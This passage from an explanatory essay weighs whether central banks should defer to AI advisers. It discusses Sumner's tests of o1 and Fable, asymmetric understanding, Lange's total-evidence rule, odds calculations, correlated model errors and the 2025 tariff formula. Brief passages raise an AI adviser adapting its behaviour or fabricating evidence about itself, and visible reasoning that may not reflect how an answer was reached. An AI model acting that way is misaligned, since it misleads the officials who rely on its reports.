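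Cowen's other points were better. He argued that interest on reserves had been a large one-off problem for forecasters, and that researchers rightly gave it little weight as a general explanation. He said o1 was closer to the research consensus on this than Sumner was. He added that Sumner had not offered a better account of inflation and was "seriously underrating o1 as a reflection of what the profession believes".

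Cowen and Sumner used different standards. Cowen was mostly asking whether o1 described economists' views accurately, while Sumner was asking whether what it wrote was true. Cowen's standard is reasonable for a textbook, but it gives no reason to believe an AI over economists, because o1 failed that standard whenever it departed from the profession's view.

Urba raised the further problem that Cowen's request had told o1 what to conclude by asking why economists reject monetarism rather than whether they should. Urba instead asked o1 for arguments on both sides about market monetarism, Sumner's school, which wants central banks to aim for steady growth in total spending. This time o1 concluded that the theory remained useful and that economists should not discard it. The answers don't strictly conflict, because the requests concerned different versions of monetarism, but a politician who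 had read only one would have got a very different impression of what "the AI" thought from one who had read only the other. Sumner said that he could do much better, but that the second answer beat what many economics students would produce.

Sumner's opinion of the models rose as they improved. Later that month, in the comments on Econlib's *Is inflation meaningful*, he agreed with Cowen that o1 Pro gave more sophisticated analysis than earlier systems. In *The artificial macroeconomist*, he assumes that a superintelligence will eventually surpass him. In *Not just a cheap date* (2026), he reported that he was "increasingly impressed" by the intelligence of Fable, an Anthropic model.

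By then Urba was using Fable to test Sumner's view that the Fed caused the recession of 2008–09 by keeping money too tight. Sumner wrote in *The empire strikes back* (2026) that the exercise was helping him see how language models could give useful feedback. In Sumner's *July 2026 links* (2026), Fable made the strongest case it could against him. It estimated that the Fed's visible mistakes, such as leaving rates unchanged the day after Lehman Brothers failed, accounted for a point or two of the eight- or nine-point shortfall in total spending. On this argument, to blame the Fed for the rest, Sumner would have to show that it could have announced a much bolder policy during a panic and been believed. Fable then identified the weakest part of its own case.

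Current models are far better than the one that failed a question about oil in 2024, and anyone who relies on that exchange to dismiss them is out of date. But Sumner changed his mind because he had read the models' work on his own subject, not because anyone had announced AGI. He also did not defer to Fable. In a related post, *Fable responds*, he answered it point by point, as few citizens could have done, and warned readers that its reply "requires a deep understanding of macro theory".

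Fable's text usefully cautioned that its own concessions are easy to make and should be given less weight than Sumner's. Sumner gives up some pride when he concedes a point, which makes his concessions more informative.

### Understanding that people cannot share

In 2024 Sumner worried that the AI did not understand economics. Brunnermeier's Jackson Hole paper deals with the opposite possibility, that AI systems will come to understand more than people do and be unable to explain what they understand.

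He defines understanding relative to a question. The question fixes what someone wants to know, which policy changes the answer must hold up under, and how much error is acceptable. A person or machine understands the matter if adding further correct detail to their picture of the world would not change the answer by more than that margin. In symbols, a simple model M gives an answer a(M, i) for each policy change i. It amounts to understanding if, for every correct and more detailed model M′ and every policy change in the question,

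|a(M, i) − a(M′, i)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the acceptable error.

For example, suppose the bank wants to know, to within 0.1 points, how much a quarter-point cut would lower unemployment within a year. Its model predicts 0.2 points. If adding an accurate account of how banks lend changes the answer to 0.25, the model passes this test. But if adding an accurate account of mortgages, many of which have fixed rates, changes the answer to 0.05, it has moved 0.15 points from the original prediction, so the bank did not understand the effect of the cut. Understanding in this sense can be refuted but never proved, because another correct detail might always change the answer by more than 0.1 points.

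The definition separates the ability to forecast from the ability to predict the effects of a policy change, which the term "AGI" does not distinguish. A model may predict inflation well as long as the central bank keeps behaving as it has, but be wrong about what would happen if the bank changed course, because households and firms would change their behaviour too. Economists call this the Lucas critique. A system could therefore understand the forecast in the advice to cut interest rates but not the causal claim.

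Economists have long studied cases in which one side has more information than the other. If the bank's staff have seen unpublished jobs figures, they can tell a citizen the figures, and the citizen will know what they mean. Brunnermeier uses "asymmetric understanding" for cases in which an AI can reliably predict how people will respond, while people's best picture of the AI leads them to misread it. Explaining the AI's decision to them doesn't help, because it depends on categories that have no counterpart in human thinking. The term applies only if the AI also understands the matter, so it excludes a system that is unpredictable because it is erratic.

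Brunnermeier's main illustration is a 2016 game of Go in which the program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators at first took AlphaGo's 37th move for a mistake, and only later saw how strong it was. In his introduction, Brunnermeier writes that people cannot bridge the gap in understanding "even in principle", but in this example they did. Such a gap may therefore be temporary, and nobody knows how long one would last in economic policy.

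An AI whose decisions nobody can reconstruct would undermine the ordinary way in which people trust experts. Hardly anyone checks an expert's claims personally, so people rely on qualifications, peer review, regulators and courts. Brunnermeier argues that this is justified as long as somebody in the network understands each part, can detect serious errors and can impose consequences for them. A citizen may trust the central bank, whose governor trusts the staff, who trust their models because they can examine how the models work. If the staff instead trust such an AI, nobody in the chain can check its decisions.

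The further a system's abilities exceed those of all human experts, the harder it is for any of them to verify its advice. This is a problem for anyone who argues for deferring to a system because it is called AGI.

Brunnermeier offers this as an adverse scenario to prepare for, not as a forecast. He expects AI to help central banks read current economic conditions, supervise banks and analyse crises, and thinks the advantages likely outweigh the risks.

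### Visible reasoning

Many language models now display a series of reasoning steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps may not explain the answer because, as Brunnermeier points out, they are another output of the model and not a guaranteed record of how it reached the answer.

In a conceptual paper that reports no experiment of its own, Lack and colleagues worry that text such as "I initially assumed X, but on reflection I revise that" encourages readers to think of the system as something that reasons, because it resembles a person deliberating. In their view, readers become likely to defer when they also think the system is more expert or more accurate than they are. Seeing it as something that reasons isn't enough, since people know that other people reason and still wouldn't ask just anyone to calculate a drug dose. On this account, visible reasoning and the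 label "AGI" would together encourage deference, because the label suggests that the system reasons better than the reader does.

The cited evidence comes mostly from medicine and often concerns other kinds of explanation. In one study, clinicians saw AI explanations that conflicted with known medical facts, and some concluded that the model must know something they did not. In a study of skin condition diagnosis, lay people who saw explanations became more inclined to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its wrong advice.

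Lack and colleagues conclude that developers and teachers should discourage people from asking models for their reasons, but this goes too far for economic policy. Sumner could criticize o1's essay only because it gave reasons, and whether his criticisms are right doesn't depend on whether those reasons had produced its conclusion. If the study of skin conditions is a guide, a chief economist would benefit more than a citizen from reading an AI's reasoning, with less risk.

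### Whether economists are easier to follow

Lay people cannot follow economists' models. If they should distrust an AI because they cannot follow its reasoning, they should also distrust the Federal Reserve's economists, and few people would accept that conclusion.

This argument successfully answers the demand that each listener personally understand the advice. It even has some force when nobody understands the advice. Doctors gave patients aspirin from 1899, but scientists explained how it works only in 1971. Lack and colleagues report a similar argument by the philosopher Alex John London, who holds that good clinical trials can justify using a drug, or an AI system, without an explanation of how it works.

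But doctors came to trust aspirin through its use in very many patients. Its effects are stable and, as Brunnermeier notes, it does not adapt its behaviour or fabricate evidence about itself. A bank's AI adviser may have none of these advantages, so the bank may have less reason to trust advice it can't understand than a doctor has to trust aspirin.

The comparison also leaves out scrutiny by other economists. A citizen who can't follow an economist's model can still know that rivals who understand it are looking for mistakes. Sumner and Cowen never settled their argument, but together they identified which of o1's claims were doubtful and why. Economists can examine an AI's stated arguments in the same way, and if those arguments persuade them, the citizen has good reason to accept the conclusion.

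In the disputed rate decision, though, most of the economists have heard the AI's case for a cut and still want to hold the rate. They may be missing something, as the Go commentators were in 2016, or the AI may be wrong. The rest of the game, which AlphaGo won, helped the commentators find out. A central bank that trusted the AI and cut its rate would not get such a clear answer.

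## The case for weighing AI advice as evidence

A central bank that can't tell whether the AI or its economists have made a mistake can treat both recommendations as evidence and ask what the evidence supports overall. Philosophers call this the total evidence view, and Lange defends a version of it for AI. The listener adds an authority's verdict to their other reasons as a strong reason, whereas under preemption the verdict replaces those reasons. For example, an official who sees shops raising their prices still counts this as a reason to expect inflation after a more accurate adviser has forecast a fall, though she may conclude that the adviser is right.

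### When to withhold deference

Lange turns the view into a rule. Once a user rightly regards an AI system as an authority, the user should defer to it unless at least one of these is true:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors;
- a comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees;
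- the user has evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider.

A bank could easily ask a question outside the validated domain. Suppose it has compared the AI's inflation forecasts with outcomes for five years and found them accurate. That record supports the forecast in the advice to cut rates, but not the causal claim or the weighting. If all five years were calm, the record may not even support a forecast made just after a war has doubled the price of oil.

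A run of forecasts that were too low might be evidence of recurring error. If the AI underestimated inflation in nine of the last ten quarters, the official should not simply accept its new forecast that inflation will fall to 2%, but she could still use it, for example by adding the average shortfall.

In the example, most of the economists disagree with the AI and want to hold the rate. Under Lange's rule, the bank should not defer to the AI if these economists are about as reliable as it is, but their disagreement does not rule out deferring if they are much less reliable. Lange sets no threshold for "comparably reliable", so anyone using the rule to settle such a dispute must first find out how accurate the AI and the economists are.

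The official might have evidence that the AI hasn't seen, such as a confidential report that two large lenders are about to restrict credit. Rising shop prices would not usually qualify, since the AI has probably seen the published price data. If the bank's rules stop the official from showing the AI the report, she has to weigh it against the AI's advice herself.

### Whether this differs from preemption

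On Lange's view, the user still defers when none of the four grounds applies. A critic could therefore call the view preemption with a list of exceptions, and preemptionists could accept most of the list. They claim only that people should defer to real authorities, and a system that is biased or outside its domain is not a real authority. Preemption also leaves open which of two equally good authorities to follow.

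His definition is also in some tension with his rule. The AI's verdict always joins the user's own reasons under the definition, but the rule has officials set their reasons aside if the AI has already considered them, much as preemptionists would.

If an official weighs the AI's advice as evidence, several weak reasons against its verdict can together outweigh it. Preemption rules this out, however many reasons there are. Weighing the advice also lets her be less confident when her own view differs from the AI's, even if she still follows the AI.

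Preemptionists answer that an official who keeps weighing her own reasons will be less accurate, because she will sometimes overrule a better adviser. Constantin and Grundmann, who defend preemption, argue that she should set those reasons aside because of how evidence loses its force. Evidence can lose its force because other evidence contradicts it or because it turns out to be a poor guide. They add that it can also do so because its source is not credible enough. This would mean the official should stop relying on her reading of shop prices because the AI reads them better, even if nothing contradicts her.

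This answer works fairly well when one official disagrees with one better adviser. It works less well when several people disagree with the AI, because their combined judgment can be more accurate than the AI's even if each of them is less accurate alone.

Lange admits that his view is "demanding in practice". Developers would have to build systems that people can interpret, keep the data on each subject up to date, and report errors and biases openly. He grants that some will call these requirements unrealistic for commercial products that companies are under pressure to release quickly, but he thinks high-stakes decisions warrant them.

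The view demands a lot of users too. A citizen can learn from the news that economists disagree with an AI, but is unlikely to notice when a question falls outside the AI's domain or when the AI has missed something. Lange sees a benefit in asking experts to watch for such problems, since this keeps them in practice and gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral or political values. The view also explains why it can be reasonable, and not just prejudice against new technology, to distrust an AI with secret training data and no track record.

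### Combining advisers by multiplying odds

The definition and the rule leave open how much weight the bank should give each adviser. The bank can use probability theory to work this out if the question is factual and has two possible answers. Suppose everyone agrees that a cut is right if it would lower unemployment within a year without pushing inflation above 3%, and that holding is right otherwise. The remaining numbers are invented.

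Before hearing any advice, the bank thinks a cut is as likely to be right as wrong, so the odds are 1 to 1. An AI that is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct, then recommends a cut. It is four times as likely to do so if a cut is right (80%) as if a cut is wrong (20%), so the bank multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 1 in favour of a cut.

Three economists, each right 70% of the time, recommend holding. Each is 7/3 times as likely to say this if holding is right, so the bank divides the odds by 7/3 three times. If the advisers' errors are independent, the result is:

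odds for a cut = 4 ÷ (7/3)³ ≈ 0.31

probability that a cut is right = 0.31 ÷ (1 + 0.31) ≈ 24%

| Advice the bank has heard | Odds for a cut | Chance that the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.00 | 80% |
| AI against one economist | 1.71 | 63% |
| AI against two economists | 0.73 | 42% |
| AI against three economists | 0.31 | 24% |

The AI is more accurate than any of the economists, but two of them are enough to outweigh it.

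The calculation also shows a weakness in following whichever source has the better record. If the bank always took the majority view of these three economists, it would be right 78% of the time. The AI is right 80% of the time, so a preemptionist comparing the two records would follow the AI. But when all three economists agree and the AI disagrees, following the AI would be a mistake about three times in four. The preemptionist could fix this by separately tracking how often the panel's unanimous verdicts are right, but a bank that weighs each piece of advice wouldn't need this fix.

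### Economists who share a source

The 24% figure assumes that the economists make their mistakes independently. If all three repeat the same forecast, and that forecast is right 70% of the time, the bank has only one piece of evidence and should divide the odds by 7/3 only once. That leaves the AI with a 63% chance of being right.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out when a second opinion adds anything. Suppose economist X has already recommended holding, and Y now recommends it too. Y's advice changes the odds by this ratio:

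P(Y says hold, given that X does and holding is right) ÷ P(Y says hold, given that X does and holding is wrong)

If Y copies everything X says, the probability that Y agrees with X is 1 whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y copies imperfectly and agrees with X 80% of the time in both cases, because the ratio of the two probabilities is still 1. Y's agreement is evidence only if Y had some chance of noticing that X was mistaken, perhaps by using different data or by checking X's reasoning.

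Another philosopher, John Pollock, suggested to Goldman that people may assume experts' opinions are independent until they have evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed because people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person or group. His point applies to economists, who use the same official statistics and often similar models. But economists also criticise each other's work, so they rarely just repeat one another's opinions.

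Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the bank's three economists are all repeating one forecast, and that otherwise they work independently. The AI then has about a 50% chance of being right, so the bank can't tell which side the evidence favours until it asks the economists how they reached their views.

### Why AI models share mistakes

Asking more AI systems would help the bank only if they don't all make the same mistakes. If three models, each right 80% of the time, all recommend a cut and their errors are independent, the chance that a cut is right is 98%. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 80%.

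Language models are unlikely to be independent of one another, because they learn from overlapping collections of text. Those collections include both economists' writing and popular misunderstandings of it, which models can repeat. In February 2023, Scott Sumner reported on Econlib that ChatGPT had missed an economics question that students usually get wrong, about what a rise in the price of oil reveals about consumption. He then drew on his 35 years of teaching to choose questions about interest rates and monetary policy that he expected it to miss, and its answers were inconsistent in the way he had predicted.

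Sumner concluded that ChatGPT was "like a mirror" of the strengths and weaknesses in people's understanding of economics. His test used a handful of questions and an early model, and newer models have answered the oil question correctly. The test is still useful evidence about where mistakes come from, because he chose the interest-rate questions expecting the model to get them wrong.

In larger tests, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that pairs of models often gave the same answer to standard test questions when both were wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. More accurate models tended to agree more often when both were wrong, so a second model's answer may not become any more independent as models improve.

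*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that when several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although 98% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Some of the gap may come from giving weaker models an equal vote. The subject was law rather than economics, but models learn both in much the same way.

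An AI can share mistakes with economists as well as with other AIs. If it has mostly learned to repeat what economists write, its agreement with them adds little evidence, but shared mistakes make its disagreement with them more informative. In the earlier example of an official and an AI, the AI was right in 68% of their disagreements if their errors were independent, but in 86% (18 out of 21) if they tended to make the same mistakes. Multiplying the odds as if the AI and the economists were independent could therefore give the AI too little credit when they disagree.

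### The tariff formula of April 2025

In April 2025, several chatbots gave similar, bad answers to a question about trade policy. President Trump had just announced tariffs on dozens of countries, and the White House published a formula for them. Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) explained that the government had set two of the formula's terms, ε and φ, at 4 and 0.25, so they multiplied to 1 and made no difference. The formula therefore divided the US trade deficit with a country by US imports from it, and the government then halved the result. If the United States imported $100 billion of goods from a country and sold it $40 billion, the deficit would be $60 billion, the formula would give 60%, and the tariff would be 30%.

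Users of the social network X noticed that chatbots would suggest something very similar to Trump's tariff formula. Roberts (2025), in *Trump’s tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols. No one is sure why*, relayed a report by the technology site The Verge that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all produced a version of the formula when users asked for an "easy" way to end trade deficits and make trade fair for the United States. The Verge tried this itself and got largely the same results. It used both the wording from those posts and further questions, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

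The four answers matched, but economists thought the formula was wrong. Oren Ziv, a trade economist at Michigan State University, told ABC News (2025) that 99% of trade economists had never seen a formula like it. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, found that even if the formula were accepted, the government had used the wrong value for φ. Its paper *Trump's Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong* (2025) reported that the study the government cited implied a φ of about 0.945, not 0.25. With that value, the 30% tariff in the example would fall to about 8%, below the government's minimum of 10%. Brent Neiman, who co-wrote the cited study, agreed with the correction.

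The chatbots were therefore not repeating a consensus among economists. Their answers came partly from the question, which assumed that tariffs should remove the deficit with each country and asked for an easy method. In a similar test in Strange Loop Canon's *Vibe Governing*, the blogger told the models to set a minimum of 10%, so any match with the government's policy on that point came from his prompt. He suspected that the idea of using tariffs to put the US on an even footing came from *Death by China*, a 2011 book by Peter Navarro, who was advising Trump on trade. When several advisers answer the same leading question after learning from the same texts, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

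The blogger found that the chatbots also advised him against using the formula and explained its mistaken assumptions. Grok cautioned that the method assumed tariffs directly reduce imports, according to Futurism's *Trump Tariffs Show Signs of Being Written by AI*. These warnings were the best part of the advice, and someone who copied only the formula would have missed them.

None of these reports establishes that the US government used a chatbot. Roberts called this the "best guess so far", and Computing's *White House appears to use AI in tariff rate calculations* acknowledges that "we can't know". According to The Washington Post's *Inside President Trump's whirlwind decision to blow up global trade* (2025), aides from several agencies spent weeks preparing options, and Trump personally chose the formula. The reporters could not establish who proposed the formula, and the article does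 not mention a chatbot.

Officials contradicted each other about its origin. The White House credited the Council of Economic Advisers, but AEI quotes the council's chairman, Stephen Miran, saying that "someone else in the administration" had suggested it. The Post noted that it resembled a method Navarro had published during Trump's first term. If so, the government and the chatbots could both have drawn on Navarro's work, and their answers would match even if no official had consulted a chatbot.

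### How a novice can choose between experts

A citizen rarely knows how accurate an adviser is, let alone how independent its errors are. Goldman asked how someone who cannot judge a subject can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree about it. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

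A novice who can't follow an argument may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman thinks this is a fair sign of greater expertise, though he warns that quick, smooth replies may reflect only polish. The sign is much weaker for a language model, because it can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection, even on subjects it gets wrong. A better sign is whether economists who have read its replies find them convincing.

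Agreement among AI systems counts as evidence only after a large discount for shared mistakes. Goldman argues that a small group of reliable and independent experts can outweigh a larger group, and says he would not favour creationists over evolutionary scientists even if the creationists outnumbered the scientists. By the same reasoning, an economist who reached an AI's conclusion from separate data could add more support for it than ten more chatbots that agreed.

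Credentials carry over to AI less well, because a model that passes an economics exam may still fail at simpler tasks. Goldman also thinks it reasonable to trust people trained by proven experts. A citizen can't similarly infer that one AI model is trustworthy because an earlier one was, even when both come from the same company. But if economists have tested a particular model on interest-rate questions, their appraisal of it is worth about as much as their appraisal of a colleague.

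Companies build AI systems, so evidence of their interests matters when judging the systems' advice. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A citizen can ask who built an AI and what the builder would gain from its advice.

Some biases are easier to detect in an AI than in a human adviser, who would remember being asked the same question before. An official can ask an AI the question in two separate conversations, once as someone who hopes for a rate cut and once as someone who hopes for a hold, and see whether the advice changes.

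Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can sometimes score answers they couldn't judge at first, because a question can become easier with time. In 2001 an ordinary person couldn't tell whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Similarly, a citizen who can't forecast inflation can look up the figure a year later. Track records work very well for AI, since a bank can store every forecast a model makes with its date, as long as it starts a new record when the developer changes the model. Numerical forecasts are the most useful, because someone guessing at random between cut, hold and raise would be right about a third of the time.

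Novices can also check some claims about cause and effect. They can tell that a mechanic knows how to fix cars because the cars run again, and Goldman adds that treated systems should recover faster than untreated ones. Neither the AI nor the economists can build such a record on rate cuts, because a central bank has no untreated economy to use as a comparison.

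## The case that no adviser can settle economic policy

Some critics reject the common assumption that either the AI or the economists must have the right answer about a policy such as a rate cut. They think the obstacle lies in the questions, so a more intelligent adviser will help less than people expect. A question may have several answers depending on what the asker means, require knowledge that nobody can gather in one place, or depend on whose interests should come first.

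### Questions with more than one answer

In *The artificial macroeconomist*, Sumner imagines someone asking a superintelligence for the fiscal multiplier, which is how much the economy grows for each dollar the government gives people through tax cuts or benefits. Sumner thinks the multiplier has no precise value, such as 2.67, because it depends on what the central bank does in the meantime.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government cuts taxes by $100 billion. If the central bank leaves its interest rate alone, total spending rises by $150 billion, so the multiplier is 1.5. If the bank instead raises its rate enough to keep total spending on its previous path, the multiplier is zero. Both answers are correct, because "holding monetary policy constant" can mean holding either the interest rate or the path of total spending constant. Sumner disputes that an unchanged interest rate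 is the natural choice, even though the Fed sets that rate, because the Fed targets inflation and moves the rate as needed to meet that target.

A rate cut raises the same difficulty. If the AI claims that a quarter-point cut would lower unemployment by 0.2 points, it has left out what the central bank will do next. The effect would be tiny if the bank reversed the cut at its next meeting, and much larger if firms took it as the first of four. Two advisers who agree on how the economy works could therefore give different numbers.

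This is a good reason to ask more precise questions, but not to give up on advisers. Once the asker specifies what the bank will do, the size of the multiplier is an ordinary question about cause and effect, and some advisers will estimate it better than others. If the asker leaves that out, a good adviser would notice and ask.

The problem in Sumner's other example, measuring inflation, is harder to fix. The Fed's preferred price index has risen about eightfold since 1959, which implies that $12,500 then was worth as much as $100,000 today. But Sumner suspects that his daughter would rather have $100,000 today than even $100,000 in 1959, when nobody could use a phone to have a poke bowl delivered. To produce a single inflation rate for the whole period, someone has to decide how much new goods and services are worth, and people value them differently. He concludes that even a superintelligence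 will never find the "true" rate.

He is probably right about 1959, but a central bank mostly compares one year with the next. The goods in the shops change much less in a year, so disagreements about how to value new ones matter less. The Fed has also chosen one index for its 2% target, and an adviser can be right or wrong about next year's figure for that index even if no index measures "true" inflation.

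### Tic-tac-toe and Go

Sumner also has a more general reason to expect modest gains. He could play tic-tac-toe against a superintelligence a hundred times and draw every game, but he would lose a hundred games of Go to AlphaGo. The advantage of AI over people seems to grow with the complexity of the problem, and he thinks the basics of macroeconomics are closer to tic-tac-toe. On his account there are only three:

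- changes in the value of money explain most long-run inflation;
- wages and prices adjust slowly, so an unexpected change in total spending affects jobs and output for a while;
- wars, pandemics and other "real" shocks also move the economy.

The philosopher David Hume would have recognised all of this in the mid-eighteenth century, and Sumner can't imagine a plausible alternative. He quotes the economist Milton Friedman, who thought economists had advanced on Hume in only two ways. They had a firmer grasp of the magnitudes, and they had gone "one derivative beyond Hume", from the level of prices to the rate at which prices rise.

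The comparison with games supports a weaker conclusion than Sumner draws. Go also has simple rules, and AlphaGo won by choosing better moves. Knowing that a rate cut raises spending is like knowing the rules, but a central bank also needs to know how much spending will rise and how soon. Friedman listed these magnitudes as one of the two areas of progress.

Sumner himself expects a superintelligence to help with some of this. It might work out the best target for monetary policy, or the best interest rate at a given moment. It might have far more current information about the economy than people have and draw better conclusions from asset prices. It might also establish whether a central bank can stabilise the economy alone or needs help from taxes and government spending. If central banks adopted his own scheme, in which a betting market on the growth of total spending would guide policy,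 he would expect only marginal gains from a superintelligence, though he admits he can't be certain.

He also argues that large economies are easier to predict than small ones. If overfishing destroyed Iceland's fishing industry, Iceland would suffer badly. A similar collapse would hardly affect the United States, because shocks to its many industries largely average out.

### Knowledge spread among millions of people

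In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that national statistics are so stable because people keep making small adjustments, not because random changes average out. For example, when one supplier fails to deliver, another steps in at once. The people making these adjustments act on knowledge that no statistician has.

Hayek argued against proposals to run an economy from a central planning board. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) describes one version, in which the board would set prices and revise them whenever shortages or surpluses appeared. Hayek granted that if a single mind knew every resource and everyone's preferences, finding the best plan would be a matter of pure logic, but he objected that no mind could know all this. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows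 which machine is idle. Statistics omit such details because they lump together things that differ in location and quality.

Prices allow people to use one another's knowledge without collecting it. In Hayek's example, a source of tin disappears and the price of tin rises. Manufacturers use less tin because it costs more, and some switch to substitutes. Those substitutes then become more expensive too, so the people who use them also economise. Almost none of these people need to know that a source of tin was lost.

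Hayek conceded that a group of well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, although someone still has to choose the experts. By scientific knowledge he meant knowledge of general rules. How interest rates affect hiring is a question about such rules, so his argument is compatible with deferring to a superior adviser on it.

### Whether AI could gather that knowledge

Acemoglu (2023), an economist at MIT, suggested that AI may have changed the terms of this debate. Robson and Tosi reply in *AI and Political Economy* that a planning AI would have to follow the relevant thoughts of everyone in the economy in real time and model the other AI systems that people and firms use, including those systems' models of one another. They call this impossible. But their standard is too high, because a planner would only have to do as well as markets, which don't track people's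 thoughts either and register only what people buy and sell.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It turns knowledge that only the person on the spot used to have into data that a head office can store and copy, and it lets the head office process more of that data. Walmart's headquarters, for example, can use checkout records to learn things about customers that only a local shopkeeper once knew.

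They compare a firm whose head office controls every site with one whose local managers control their own. If local knowledge can't be transferred, their model favours the managers. If it can, and the sites are alike, central control is sure to produce more when

λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α(N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

Here N is the number of sites, and K is the number the head office can process. λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value the manager could achieve without the head office. With ten sites and an α of 0.2, coordination has to make extra effort about 2.5 times as valuable if the head office can process only five sites, but only about 1.24 times as valuable if AI lets it process all ten.

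Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that AI can fail in rare situations with little data, and that local decisions may work better in turbulent periods. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that AI could also bring knowledge to local decision-makers, for example by giving a local restaurant owner the forecasting skills of a large chain. He also doubts that a model of firms supports sweeping conclusions about command economies.

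### Setting a single price

Advising on an interest rate takes far less knowledge than planning an economy. A central bank that cuts its rate changes one price and leaves firms and households to decide what to make, buy and sell. It needs a good estimate of how much total spending will rise, but it doesn't need to know which cargo ships have spare room. Better data could improve that estimate. In December 2025, when the official jobs figures were late, an adviser with reliable daily data on hiring would have had an advantage.

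In *Knowledge Problems with Discretionary Monetary Policy*, Boettke, Salter and Smith (2021) argue that this understates the difficulty. They accept that some of a central bank's information problems are technical and could in principle be solved, but they call the problem of reacting in real time to changes in the demand for money unsolvable. Suppose worried households each keep an extra $500 in the bank. Total spending will fall unless the central bank loosens policy, but at first it can't tell whether the households have set the money aside or are about to spend it. Writing for AIER, a free-market research institute, Salter compares the central banker's problem to the central planner's. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar objection, that an optimal policy would require predicting its effects on the plans of millions of people.

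These critics give good reasons to doubt that any central bank will find the perfect rate. But a central bank has to set some rate, and its errors can be larger or smaller. An AI that detected a change in the demand for money two weeks before the economists did would give better advice, even if it was also late. The critics' argument applies equally to human advisers, so it is no reason to prefer them to an AI.

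In a 2024 post on Econlib, Sumner argued for relying on markets because traders will use any AI systems that forecast better than they do, and market prices will then reflect those forecasts. He thought that no single AI would be smarter than a market containing many clever people and many AIs. This is plausible for forecasts, but he recognised that a market can't determine whether the central bank should target inflation or total spending, because no later data would clearly show which was right.

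### Identical forecasts, opposite advice

As in the earlier example, two advisers can agree that a cut would leave unemployment 0.2 points lower and inflation 0.1 points higher, and still disagree about making it. Their choice can also depend on how far unemployment and inflation are from their goals. Suppose both advisers think inflation should be 2% and the lowest sustainable unemployment rate is 4.2%, and they make the same forecasts for a year from now, again with invented numbers.

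| | Inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| If the bank holds | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| If the bank cuts | 2.9% | 4.6% |

Economists often score such outcomes by squaring each miss and adding the results, so that large misses count for more than their size alone would suggest:

score = (inflation − 2)² + w × (unemployment − 4.2)²

A lower score is better, and w is the weight on unemployment. An adviser who sets w at 1 scores holding at 1.00 and cutting at 0.97, and so recommends a cut. An adviser who sets w at 0.5 scores holding at 0.82 and cutting at 0.89, and so recommends a hold. The recommendation switches when w is 0.85.

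Choosing the weight means comparing some people's gains with other people's losses. In a country with 100 million workers, the cut would mean 200,000 fewer people out of work. It would also cost a pensioner with a fixed income of $20,000 about $20 a year in higher prices. An AI might predict exactly who would gain and who would lose, but someone would still have to decide how many $20 losses are acceptable for each job gained.

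Officials can disagree without weighing their goals differently. In October 2026 the Federal Open Market Committee voted 10–2 to hold its rate at 3.75% to 4%. Mint's *Fed holds rates, says more data will help next decision* reported that the two dissenters, Governor Lisa Cook and Cleveland Fed president Beth Hammack, wanted a quarter-point rise. Consumer price inflation had reached 3.7% while unemployment held steady at around 4.2%, according to IndustryWeek's *US Fed Holds Interest Rates Steady Despite Surging Inflation*. The Committee said more information would help it decide how to bring inflation down. Before the meeting, Wendy Edelberg of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, had said the economic case for a rise was just as compelling as in September, when the Fed did raise its rate. The dispute seems largely about evidence and timing, and a better forecaster might have resolved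 some of it.

### Asking an AI about total utility

In his 2024 Econlib post, Sumner suggested that AI might be more useful for choosing the Fed's target than for forecasting. He imagined asking AIs a similar question, whether the death penalty raises or lowers the "aggregate utility of society", or everyone's wellbeing added together. He told readers who found this unsettling that AIs were very far from being able to answer and might never be able to.

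Someone who asks an AI which policy gives the highest total utility has already decided that the total is what matters, so the AI's answer wouldn't make the choice of weights a factual question. Suppose that if the central bank holds the interest rate, one worker loses a job and 100 units of wellbeing, while if it cuts the rate, 1,000 pensioners lose 0.2 units each, or 200 altogether. Holding the rate gives the higher total. Someone who gives priority to whoever would lose most may still favour the cut, and measuring wellbeing more accurately wouldn't show that they were wrong.

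Some philosophers believe that moral questions have correct answers. If they are right, a superior adviser might know those answers better than people do. But the bank would struggle to tell, because no published figure can confirm that a weighting is correct, and an AI's weighting might reflect the political lean that researchers have measured in some models. An AI could still help officials think about values, for instance by showing them that the weights behind their last two votes were inconsistent.

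### Who answers for bad advice

Sumner's Econlib post also quotes Vasant Dhar, who asked some central bankers over lunch whether AI could do a central bank's work. They thought it might model the economy better than they did, but concluded that they would still need "humans to blame". People who have lost their jobs or savings because of a bad decision may want to question whoever made it, and to overrule or dismiss them if they keep failing.

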